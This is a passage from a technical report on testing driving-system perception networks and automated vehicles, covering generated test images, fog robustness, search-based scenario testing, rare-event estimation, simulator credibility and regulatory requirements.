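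The team made the requirements weaker than the traffic law they are based on. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, and the network only has to avoid accelerating, even if it doesn't brake. A valid failure therefore clearly violates the law, but a pass doesn't show that the network complies with it.

Across handwritten digits, faces and driving scenes, automatic classifiers found that 91.9% of the generated images met the condition. The average for the seven driving requirements was 82.3%. Some failures revealed a fault in the requirement. The network often failed to slow down for a red light, but the lights in the failing images were far away, so the team suggested adding a distance to the requirement.

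*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) starts from images that the network handles correctly and changes one meaningful feature that should be irrelevant to the requirement. An expert arranges the features in a tree, for example from "vehicle in front" to "colour" to "green". A diffusion-based editor changes only the chosen feature. In the failing cases, a second model describes how the edited image differs from the original, so the tester knows where to look more closely in the next round.

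For the rule against accelerating towards a close vehicle, changing the vehicle's colour to green made the network fail in 39.7% of tests, and changing the vehicle to a truck made it fail in 10.5%. For the rule against steering left out of the leftmost lane, changing the lighting made it fail in 29.1% of tests, changing the traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

On average, 16.3% of SeFaR's tests revealed a failure. This figure excludes combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round, so the average over all combinations would be lower. The network that had trouble with green vehicles was trained on simulator data, and its test images came from generators trained on pictures from the CARLA simulator. A carmaker would therefore need to repeat the test with recordings from its own camera.

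### How many failures come from invalid images

An image is invalid if the camera could never produce it or if the expected answer is wrong. Researchers count different things when they report rates of invalid images.

| Tool | What the researchers checked | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTest | All 6,339 reported errors, by hand | 2% (130 false alarms) |
| RBT4DNN | Generated driving images, by classifier | 17.7% |
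| RBT4DNN | 30 failures of one driving requirement, by hand | 100% |
| SeFaR | Edited driving images, by classifier | 8.7% |

The 100% is for the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. All 30 sampled failures had a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate. Mozumder and colleagues report a false positive rate of only 11.3% for this requirement because they divide the invalid failures by all generated tests, including those the network passed. An engineer investigating the failures needs to know what share of the failures are invalid. After the team changed the images used for fine-tuning, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also invalid.

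Invalid images tend to be overrepresented among failures, because a sound network often fails a test whose expected answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the images are invalid and the network fails all of them, along with 1% of the valid ones. In 1,000 images, that makes 50 invalid failures and about 10 valid ones, so 84% of the failures come from invalid images even though 95% of all the images are valid. This problem gets worse as the network improves and matters less when a network fails most of its tests. For example, SeFaR's changes to the whole background made the network break the leftmost-lane rule in about 90% of tests, and the roughly 10% of images that did not meet the condition can't account for that.

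For each requirement, a team should have people inspect a random sample of failures and a sample of passes without knowing which is which. Classifiers can sort large numbers of images, but they accept some invalid images and reject some valid ones. Mozumder and colleagues inspected edited images that SeFaR's classifier had rejected and found that many were valid.

### Matching the camera and the ODD

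A car's camera reduces noise, adjusts exposure and compresses the range between bright and dark before the network receives the image. Noise that a tester adds to the finished image skips the noise reduction, so it may be much stronger than anything the network would receive on the road. Artificial fog is also unrealistic if the real camera would have raised the contrast. Where the supplier permits it, the team should alter the raw sensor values and then run the camera's own processing. Otherwise, it can film a test chart under measured conditions and adjust the alteration until the altered image matches the filmed one.

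Each alteration also needs to correspond to a condition in the ODD or a known camera fault. Fog down to a stated visibility qualifies, as does a black patch the size of a mud splash. Zigzag lines don't, and the practitioners at Volvo Cars doubted that pixel patterns do. Images without such a link can still help in training, but the network's failures on them don't count against the requirement.

### A fog requirement, worked through

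Suppose the ODD of the hypothetical pedestrian brake includes fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. The network must miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres at any permitted visibility. All the results below are invented.

**Severity.** In fog, light from an object fades with distance while scattered light from the fog is added to it. Koschmieder's law, the standard formula for this, gives the brightness of a pixel as

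$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}), \qquad \beta \approx \frac{3}{V},$$

where $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $V$ the visibility. At a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of the original contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. An image filter that fades the whole picture equally gets this wrong. The team needs the distance of every pixel, for example from a lidar recording, and chooses visibilities of 400, 200 and 100 metres as its severity levels.

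The test uses 1,000 images, each from a recording of a different pedestrian. All the recordings were made under an overcast sky because scenes in fog don't have sharp shadows. The test applies the fog formula to the raw sensor values and then runs the camera's own processing on the result.

The metamorphic relation requires that if the network detects a pedestrian in the clear image, it also detects the same pedestrian in the foggy one, with a box that overlaps the correct box by at least half. The relation also holds if the network misses the pedestrian in both images, so the team also uses the labels to count all misses.

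To check that the artificial fog images are valid, the team films a dummy on a test track at several distances in fog of measured visibility and compares its contrast with that of the pedestrians in the images. Two people then look for faults in the artificial images, such as a sharp outline around a pedestrian in fog, and the team replaces any faulty images before running the network. The reviewers must not reject an image merely because the pedestrian is hard to see. If nobody can find the pedestrian even though the fog matches the measurements and lies within the operational design domain (ODD), the requirement is too strict for the camera.

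The network may miss at most 56 of the 1,000 pedestrians at each level if the test is to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 7%.

| Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Pedestrians missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 30 | Pass |
| 400 m | 69% | 34 | Pass |
| 200 m | 47% | 48 | Pass |
| 100 m | 22% | 83 | Fail |

Of the 83 misses at 100 metres, 55 break the metamorphic relation, and the network had missed the other 28 in clear air too. If the team had counted only broken relations, it would have reported 55 misses and passed the network. After counting all 83, it can improve the network and repeat the test with new images, or limit the ODD to visibility of at least 200 metres, provided the car can detect when visibility falls below that.

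### From a missed image to a missed pedestrian

A failed image test doesn't necessarily mean that the car would drive unsafely. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, which is a third of a second at 30 frames per second. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.6 metres in that time. If the pedestrian is standing in the road 50 metres ahead, the car still has ample room to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 17 metres ahead, the car has only about 12 metres left after the misses but needs 16 to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h. An image test counts ten misses in both cases. It also counts a pedestrian reported on an empty road as an error, although an emergency braking system like SMIRK would ignore the report unless the radar also raised an alarm at that moment.

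A network could pass every image test and still fail in the car, because the car's own behaviour can produce images that the test set lacks. Hard braking tips the nose of the car down, which moves a pedestrian up in the picture. Recordings from cars that never braked hard contain no such frames, so a network tested on them could still fail to detect the pedestrian just after the brake engages. This matters if the software releases the brake when the detection disappears. Small steering errors can also add up, as in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues.

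The benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues can't measure the size of this gap, because its image results and driving results come from different networks. A team can measure the gap for its own brake by adding the same calibrated fog to the camera images in a closed-loop simulation, then comparing the pedestrians the network misses with those the car hits.

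## Searching for failing scenarios in simulation

A closed-loop simulator can show whether the car hits a pedestrian whom the network recognises late, but someone first has to choose the scenarios. Even for one pedestrian crossing the road, there are too many combinations of speed, distance, light and clothing to simulate. Search-based testing uses the result of each run to choose the next scenarios, so most of the computing time goes to those in which the car nearly fails.

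Engineers describe a scenario by a few parameters and give each one a range. The search first picks values at random, the simulator runs those scenarios, and a score measures how close each came to a violation. The search then keeps the scenarios that came closest, combines and alters them, simulates the new versions and repeats. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes logical scenarios, which have a range for each parameter, from concrete scenarios, which have one value per parameter and can run in a simulator. The search generates many concrete scenarios from one logical scenario.

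### A pedestrian crossing over three generations

Suppose a pedestrian steps from behind a parked van into the path of the hypothetical brake's car and has to walk 3 metres to clear it. The team varies four parameters:

- the car's speed, from 30 to 50 km/h,
- the distance to the pedestrian at the moment of stepping out, from 10 to 40 metres,
- the walking speed, from 0.8 to 2.0 m/s, and
- the height of the sun, from 5 to 60 degrees.

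This invented example assumes, for simplicity, that the car brakes for anyone in its path. The network takes 0.1 seconds to recognise a pedestrian when the sun is at 30 degrees or higher, and 0.02 seconds longer for each degree below 30. The search is not given this rule. The brakes act 0.3 seconds after recognition and slow the car at 8 m/s².

The score combines the smallest gap $d$ with the smallest time to collision $T$, which is the gap divided by the car's current speed:

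$$s = \frac{d}{10\text{ m}} + \frac{T}{2\text{ s}}$$

Both values count only while the pedestrian is in the car's path, and a collision scores 0. If the score used only the gap, a car that has stopped 2 metres from the pedestrian would score the same as one still travelling at 40 km/h at that distance.

The team also rejects any scenario in which the car could not stop in time even if its braking system recognised the pedestrian within 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, this rules out distances below 19 metres.

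| Generation | Speed (km/h) | Distance (m) | Walking speed (m/s) | Sun | Smallest gap (m) | Smallest time to collision (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 1.5 | 40° | 22.3 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 1.0 | 20° | 14.6 | 1.92 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 2.0 | 10° | 10.3 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 1.2 | 55° | 25.2 | 2.80 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 1.0 | 10° | 1.8 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
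| 2 | 40 | 35 | 2.0 | 20° | 21.6 | 2.55 | 3.43 |
| 2 | 50 | 28 | 1.0 | 20° | 7.6 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 1.3 | 10° | 8.4 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 1.0 | 5° | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 50 | 22 | 1.0 | 10° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 22 | 1.0 | 10° | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 1.0 | 20° | 4.6 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The first generation of scenarios is random. The search keeps the two with the lowest scores, 1.75 and 2.42, and swaps values between them to make two new scenarios. One of these combines the fast car and slow pedestrian with the short distance and low sun, and the car stops with 1.8 metres to spare. The search makes two more scenarios by changing one value in each parent. In the third generation, it generates a distance of 18 metres at 50 km/h, which the team's limit rules out, and then finds a collision at 22 metres. The car hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h, although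 a brake with a recognition time of 0.2 seconds would have stopped it 3 metres short.

The team sets the stopping rule in advance, for example 500 runs, or ten generations in a row without a new kind of collision. Stopping at the first collision would leave other weaknesses undiscovered. With only four parameters, the search saves few runs, since about one in 40 scenarios drawn at random from the same ranges would end in a collision. The search becomes more useful as parameters are added and failures become rarer.

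The score determines what the search can find. This score will never reveal ghost braking, which needs its own score, such as the network's highest confidence in a pedestrian who isn't there. It also can't rank collisions, because they all score 0. Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues dealt with this in *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, for tests where another vehicle cuts in front of the car. Their score measures how much of its braking capability the car would need to avoid a collision and, if the vehicles collide, adds their speed difference at impact.

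### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

The crossing example is a small evolutionary search, a black-box method that works without the network's weights. Most of the computing time goes into the simulations. In *Dance of the ADS*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) present ScenarioFuzz, which reduces this time by using a model trained on earlier test results to predict the riskiest new scenarios and simulating only those. The whole method took 60.3% less time on average than the methods they compared it with, and found 103% more failing scenarios per unit of time. *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems*, a dissertation Ul Haq (2022) wrote with the sensor supplier IEE, presents SAMOTA, which replaces some simulations with faster approximations of the simulator. Both methods can miss a failing scenario if the prediction is wrong, so a team should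 reserve some of its simulations for scenarios chosen at random.

Evolutionary methods usually score a scenario after it ends, so they can't react to what the car does during the run. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) proposes MORLOT, which changes the surroundings while the car is driving. At each time step, the software observes the situation and chooses a change, for example to the weather or to the speed of the vehicle ahead. It receives a reward based on how close the change brings the car to violating a requirement. A table stores the expected reward for each change in each situation, and the software improves these estimates through trial and error.

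MORLOT can also search for violations of several requirements in one campaign. It targets whichever remaining violation is closest to occurring, so it doesn't spend a fixed share of the budget on a requirement the car never breaks. For the pedestrian brake, it could look for missed pedestrians and ghost braking together. In more than 600 hours of computation with the end-to-end system Transfuser, it found violations more effectively and efficiently than random search and two evolutionary algorithms.

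That result may not carry over to a car at normal road speeds. In another test set-up, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) measured a top speed of only 14.4 km/h for Transfuser (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*). Engineers must also sort situations into coarse categories for the table, which may hide differences that matter. MORLOT can change the weather during a run, so a team would have to limit how fast fog can thicken. Such limits would address part of the concern about realism at Volvo Cars.

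### Calculating the hardest manageable case

CCTest calculates difficult scenarios from the car's braking and acceleration. When the tested car merges onto a main road, the hardest case has another car approaching at the speed limit $v_l$ and a stationary vehicle beyond the junction. If the tested car needs time $t$ to complete the merge, and the approaching car needs distance $B(v_l)$ to stop, the merge is safe only if the approaching car starts at least

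$$x_a = v_l\,t + B(v_l)$$

away. There must also be room for the tested car to stop behind the stationary vehicle. CCTest runs scenarios on both sides of these limits and checks whether the car merges or waits as it should.

Calculating scenarios, unlike searching for them, gives engineers a reason to take every failure seriously. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) explains that engineers can show for each failure that a correct and feasible way to drive existed. The calculation also keeps the number of vehicles small, so an engineer can understand the scenario quickly.

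However, passing the hardest case doesn't guarantee that a car will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues found that InterFuser, another end-to-end system, merged safely when a stationary vehicle was close ahead but caused some collisions when it was further away, which should have been easier. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight driving systems and found that most lacked this kind of consistency. A team using CCTest therefore has to test easier scenarios as well.

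For end-to-end systems, Li and colleagues estimated the braking distance by moving an obstacle further away until the system under test stopped in time. This distance includes any delay in recognising the obstacle, so a slow network is tested on easier scenarios. A carmaker should measure the brakes separately and use a recognition time from the requirements, such as the 0.2 seconds in the crossing example.

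### Language models that write scenario files

A large language model can turn a sentence, an accident report or a video description into a scenario file. Zhao and colleagues describe three ways. The model can fill in the values of a fixed template, write the whole file, or combine its own text with retrieved code and external tools. Templates give engineers the most control, while writing the whole file covers situations that have no template. Language models can also suggest what to test, and in a case study on emergency braking at Qualcomm, they helped identify 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual methods.

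The survey found industrial use at an early, exploratory stage in 2025. It lists 51WORLD, Huawei, IAV, Luxoft and Applied Intuition among the companies generating scenarios with language models. It also lists dSPACE and the research organisation Fraunhofer as using these models for test automation. By 2026, Volvo Cars was working on extracting scenarios with models that process both images and text, according to Song and colleagues. This adds one company and one task to the survey's list, but it doesn't show that carmakers rely on such scenarios as safety evidence.

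The survey's examples of errors are out of date. They include invalid scenario files from LLaMA and inconsistent simulator settings from GPT-4 when researchers repeated the same prompt, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Variation between answers matters less if the team saves the generated file, checks it and reuses it in every test. Traceability is harder to solve. Zhao and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires traceable scenario generation, while a language model can't reliably explain why it produced a particular scenario. Engineers can link each file to a requirement or hazard, but they then have to justify the choice themselves.

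A language model also can't predict which of its scenarios will make this particular car fail, so it makes sense to use the model to write the logical scenario, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a van, and a search to choose the parameter values.

### Estimating how likely a failure is

None of these methods measures how often the car will fail on the road. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating the probability of failure instead of trying to prove that a car always behaves correctly. Correct behavior is hard to define when, for example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. The paper's approach is to draw scenarios from a model of normal traffic and estimate how often a safety score falls below a threshold.

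Plain random sampling is the simplest way to do this. For a failure probability $p$ and a relative error $\delta$ (one standard deviation), it needs

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,\delta^2}$$

runs. A probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, which on average produce only 100 failures.

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) illustrates the idea with coins. The probability of getting heads $m$ times in a row is $1/2^m$, the product of $m$ probabilities of one half. For driving, the intermediate events are increasingly close calls.

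In the crossing example, the team would first draw random crossings from a realistic distribution and find the score that separates the most dangerous 10% from the rest. It then makes small changes to those dangerous crossings. It rejects any change that takes the score back above the threshold, and accepts the others according to how common the new crossing is in traffic. This produces a new sample of dangerous crossings in realistic proportions. The team finds the worst 10% of these, and so on. If 10% of the fourth sample are collisions, the estimated probability is

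$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.1 = 1\text{ in }10{,}000.$$

With $N$ independent scenarios in a sample, the relative variance of each factor of 0.1 is $9/N$. The scenarios in the later samples aren't independent, because each is a small change to another one. Suppose this makes the variance four times as large for those samples. The total relative variance is then $(9+3\times36)/N = 117/N$, and a relative error of 10% requires $N = 11{,}700$. Since each later sample reuses a tenth of the previous one, the four samples require about 43,000 runs. If their errors all went in the same direction, they would require about 163,000.

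| Method, for 1 in 10,000 with 10% relative error | Runs | Time on 20 simulators at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 1,000,000 | 35 days |
| Subset simulation, independent errors between samples | 43,000 | 1.5 days |
| Subset simulation, all errors in the same direction | 163,000 | 6 days |

If the team only has to show that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, subset simulation saves no runs, since 30,000 random runs without a failure would be enough. It saves more as failures get rarer. Showing that the probability is below 1 in a million takes 3 million random runs without a failure, while subset simulation can estimate a probability of that size to within 10% in about 104,000 runs under the same assumptions.

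Gyllenhammar and colleagues, some of whom work at the driving-software company Zenseact, tested subset simulation on an adaptive cruise control function with emergency braking. They fitted a statistical model with 15 parameters to 12,443 recorded cut-ins and estimated the probability of serious and critical injuries. Subset simulation gave estimates similar to those from a reference set of 193 million random simulations, with less than a thousandth of the samples. That reduction is for a single run, but the published averages combine 36 runs, whose initial samples alone total 720,000 simulations, so the comparison is not at equal precision.

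The team had to limit the function's view to 30 metres, because the unrestricted version failed so rarely that the random-sampling reference would have taken billions of simulations. Within that range, the function had perfect sensing, so the experiment didn't test a perception network. Such a network could be harder to test this way, because subset simulation depends on a score that worsens gradually as scenarios approach failure. If a network suddenly stops detecting a person in one particular coat, the scores for similar scenarios may not worsen beforehand, and the method may miss the failure and report too low a probability. Gyllenhammar and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when only about 6% of their random cut-ins produced a meaningful threat value, so they doubled the first sample.

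Importance sampling can also adapt during a campaign, as long as it records the distribution each scenario came from. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used an adaptive version to evaluate OpenPilot, a commercial driving system. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) applied the idea to automated braking, replacing the perception network with a statistical model of perception errors. This avoids rendering camera images, but the accuracy of the estimate then depends on the accuracy of the error model.

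Each of these probabilities applies to one type of scenario, so the team still has to multiply it by how often a car meets that type. Even a precise estimate will be wrong if the traffic model is wrong.

### Unavoidable collisions and meaningless passes

Many collisions that searches report are not failures of the tested car. In their review of test methods, Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that attributed 151 of AVFuzzer's 192 collisions to other vehicles. In another experiment, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, other vehicles caused all 1,109 collisions.

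Li and colleagues recommend scenarios in which the other road users obey the traffic rules, so that any collision is the tested car's fault. This restriction doesn't suit an emergency brake, whose purpose is to protect people who make mistakes. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may be to blame, but the car should still stop if it can. The team should therefore keep only scenarios in which the car could have avoided the collision, as in the crossing example. Where no simple formula can determine this, the team can use a method that Ul Haq, Shin and Briand describe in their review of earlier work. After finding a collision, the method searches for different settings of the same driving system that would have avoided it.

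The team also needs to check the scenarios that the car passes. Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the car can pass it without changing its speed. In the crossing example, three of the four first-generation scenarios are irrelevant because the pedestrian would have left the car's path before an unbraked car arrived. The team can rerun each scenario with the brake off and discard any pass in which the car still misses the pedestrian.

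ScenarioFuzz keeps pedestrians between 1 and 4 m/s and most other vehicles between 3 and 10 m/s. The upper limit for vehicles, 36 km/h, suits a city street but not a rural road. Limits on single parameters also don't exclude every absurd scenario. Without rules for combinations, the search may produce strong glare from a low sun in thick fog.

### Duplicates, file formats and repeatability

A search tends to find the same failure many times. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 scenarios from the tool DoppelTest ended in accidents, but only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove. Engineers can detect such duplicates by removing parked cars and bystanders one at a time and repeating the test. Wang and colleagues instead grouped collisions automatically into 54 categories by the vehicles' trajectories. Trajectories aren't enough to tell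 failures of a pedestrian braking system apart, because collisions with identical paths can have different causes, such as glare and a dark coat.

The team should export the remaining scenarios to a format that other tools can read. ASAM, an industry standards association, publishes OpenSCENARIO, which describes how vehicles and pedestrians move, and OpenDRIVE, which describes the road. The export should contain the concrete values of each failing scenario and the logical scenario with its ranges, so that colleagues can draw new test cases from those ranges. The team should run the exported file to check that the collision still happens, and store the camera settings, software versions and score separately.

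Repeatability also requires a fixed random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random values. The search, the simulated traffic and the sensor noise may each use their own seed, and the team has to record all of them. Fixed seeds may still not be enough. Li and colleagues found that CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so they ran every test five times. In one merging scenario, InterFuser's five runs ended variously in a safe merge, a safe wait and two kinds of collision. The team therefore has to allow computing time to repeat every failure. A collision in two of five runs is still a failure, and the team should report it as two in five instead of repeating the test until the car passes.

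## Showing that simulation results can be trusted

A collision that recurs in all five runs of a simulated scenario may never happen on the road. The simulator might make low sun more blinding than it is for the real camera, or give the car weaker brakes than it really has. A pass can be wrong for similar reasons, which is worse because teams investigate failures but rarely recheck passes. The error can come from any part of the virtual test environment, meaning the simulator, its sensor, vehicle and traffic models, and the software that connects them.

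| Part | How it could cause a false failure | How it could cause a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model | Glare is stronger than in the real lens | The lens scatters no light, so a pedestrian in front of the sun keeps too much contrast |
| Materials | A wet road reflects like a mirror | A dark coat reflects too much light |
| Vehicle model | Brake pressure builds up too slowly | The nose of the car stays level under braking, so the camera's view doesn't shift |
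| Traffic model | Pedestrians never react to the car | Pedestrians never hesitate in its path |
| Timing | An overloaded computer delivers images late | The simulated world waits while the network computes |

Timing differences between simulation and the road are easy to overlook. A real pedestrian keeps walking while the network computes, but many simulators can pause the world after each time step until the driving software responds. The network then has no delay in simulation unless the team adds one.

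A simulator may give different results on repeated runs, disagree with another simulator, or differ from reality. Repeated runs show how much its results vary, and comparing it with a second simulator can expose its peculiarities. Checking whether either simulator is right requires measurements from a real car.

### One simulator, different results on repeated runs

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites a study by Amini and colleagues, which found that inconsistent runs are quite common in simulated tests of driver assistance. Possible causes include uncertainties in the simulated environment and poor synchronisation between the simulator and the driving software. Teams often can't fix these faults because they use the simulator as the vendor supplies it.

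A team may need to run the same scenario many times to find a collision. If the scenario ends in a collision in one run out of five on average, the team has an 80% chance of missing it with one run and a 33% chance with five. The team needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

To find the cause of the variation, engineers can record the simulated camera images and feed the same recording to the network twice. If the outputs differ, the variation arises in the network's computation, for example because a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order. If they match, the cause is in the simulator or its connection to the driving software, and pausing the simulated world at each step may remove it.

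The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to state the variance of any model with a random element and to make exact re-runs possible. These requirements call for different tests. Fixing the random seed lets engineers reproduce a failure and study it. To estimate how often the failure occurs, they have to vary the seed, because otherwise they measure the same arbitrary case repeatedly.

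### Two simulators, different verdicts

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco ran a lane-keeping network in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG, so an engineer who tested only in Udacity would have recorded a pass.

MultiSim is a search method that runs every scenario in two simulators and prioritizes scenarios that produce similar, dangerous results in both. In tests on three lane-keeping systems, a failure counted as valid if it didn't depend on a particular simulator. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator. An older method that searches in each simulator separately and then merges the results reached 65%. MultiSim's clearest advantage over the older method was that it found more valid failures, up to 3.4 times as many.

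Combining results from an ensemble of simulators saves engineers from chasing the quirks of one program. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than the word "valid" suggests. If none of them models how light scatters in the lens, the car can detect a pedestrian against the sun in every simulator, yet could miss the same pedestrian on a real road. If only one models glare properly, MultiSim gives low priority to the failures that appear only in that simulator. A team should therefore find out why the simulators disagree before it discards a failure.

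*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement between simulators to save computing time. It paired a fast simulator with a detailed one for each of two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, which also run on research vehicles. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator, CARLA, produced lidar data and modelled the car as a rigid body. The fast one gave the software the true positions of all obstacles and used a much simpler model of the car's motion.

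The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. These figures overstate how well the simulators agree on failures, because nearly all the agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, which is less than 8% of those where at least one did. According to the paper, the simulators that need less computing power missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but its own precision and recall figures imply the reverse.

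SimFusion trains a classifier on such pairs to predict whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the search uses the simulator that needs less computation. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. The researchers compared SimFusion with searches that use only one simulator and with a method that skips simulations when a model can predict the score confidently enough. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, over six searches with each method.

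| Scenario and time limit | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Predicted scores | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion also ran 31% fewer detailed simulations than the searches that used only detailed simulations. Collecting the training pairs for Autoware Mini took another 7.4 hours, which is worthwhile only if the team reuses the classifier.

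Choosing a simulator at random did nearly as well as using the classifier, which the paper credits for the gains. SimFusion found only 17% more failures than random choice for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. If these percentages refer to the same counts as the table, mixing the two simulators at random accounts for about 70% of the improvement over detailed simulation alone. A team could try random mixing first, since it requires no training data.

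SimFusion is a method for finding failures, but its passes are poor evidence of safety. When the researchers reran a sample of the less detailed simulator's passes in the more detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking cases and 16% of the lane changes failed.

The detailed simulator also only approximates the road. In the braking scenario, a failure meant coming within 1 metre of the pedestrian while still moving. CARLA advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds, and a car travelling faster than 24 km/h covers more than a metre in that time, so the step size alone could change which runs count as failures. The researchers didn't repeat any of the failures on a track.

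### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Neural rendering narrows part of the gap between simulation and reality by building the simulated scene from a real recording. A program fits a three-dimensional model, for example millions of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, to the camera images and lidar points. It adjusts the model until the views from the recorded camera positions match the photographs. Engineers can then move the virtual camera or delay a pedestrian by half a second, and generate new images. This would help a company like Volvo Cars, where many scenarios are recordings that engineers can't fully modify.

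The rebuilt scene is most reliable close to the recording car's path. If the simulated car swerves 2 metres to the left, its camera should see sides of parked cars that were never filmed, so the program has to estimate how they look. Moving people are also difficult to rebuild, because their bodies and clothes change shape with every step.

Lighting is the hardest part of the simulation for the pedestrian brake. In a recording made at noon, the colour of the road is mixed with the noon light, and many combinations of material and light could produce the same pixels. To change the light to low sun, the program must separate material from light and compute new shadows and reflections. Part of the glare forms inside the lens, so a camera model has to add it afterwards. Recording the scene in low sun avoids the relighting but fixes the sun at one position.

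A team can check a rebuilt scene by leaving some recorded frames out of the fitting, rendering the same views and comparing the network's detections on the real and rendered images. Measuring pixel similarity isn't enough, because a slight blur on a distant pedestrian changes few pixels but may stop the network from detecting the person. The omitted frames also lie on the recorded path, so to check the swerve the team needs a second recording, driven 2 metres further left.

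### What the rules demand

UN Regulation No. 185, which can't enter into force before late January 2027, makes manufacturers responsible for showing that their simulations are credible. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of the simulator vendor rFpro, describes the draft of the parallel text, GTR No. 26. Under the draft, manufacturers must describe their simulation toolchains, including the scope, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. They must also estimate numerical errors and explain discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft sets no accuracy threshold or required level of detail, but calls for quality in proportion to the risk. London suspects that the drafters avoided a threshold because accuracy depends so heavily on how users configure the simulator.

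UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal of 10 June to amend the GTR draft, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limits. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a clause of Regulation No. 185 under which assessors check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. So if low sun lies outside the simulator's scope, the carmaker will have to cover it on a track or on the road.

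The toolchain's scope also matters for tests that the assessor chooses. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an explanatory proposal of 30 April, calls for virtual confirmatory tests to stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering association, would let assessors request variations of a manufacturer's scenarios if the toolchain can handle them. A manufacturer that claims too wide a scope may therefore have to defend results for conditions in which it never compared the simulation with reality.

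The European Union's 2022 text goes into more detail. A manufacturer must

- justify why the tolerated difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test,
- list the validation scenarios and the limits of their parameters,
- find out which parameters influence the results most,
- carry the uncertainties of data and models through to the final result, and add safety margins if that result is too uncertain, and
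- collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook" that it maintains for as long as it uses the simulation.

The approval authority can run its own physical tests to check the toolchain. The EU-published version of UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance, contains nearly the same list but mostly uses "should" where the EU's own rules use "shall". It also lets the assessor ask for repeat tests if virtual results don't match physical ones closely enough. The hypothetical pedestrian brake is neither an ADS nor a steering assistant, so none of these texts applies to it directly, but they are still a good template for its SOTIF evidence.

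One clause in the EU text requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulation behaves the same way in scenarios they did not validate. No finite set of tests could show this if the clause is taken literally. A sensible reading is that a team may rely on the simulation for untested combinations between tested values, for example 45 km/h after tests at 40 and 50, but has to justify using it outside that range.

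ISO (2026) published a qualification scheme for virtual test environments, ISO/PAS 34506, on 7 October. It covers tests with and without a closed loop. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme has three levels:

- Performance of the environment. For the pedestrian brake, this would include whether simulated and real cars stop in the same distance.
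- The process of developing the environment, such as how engineers calibrate it and check new versions.
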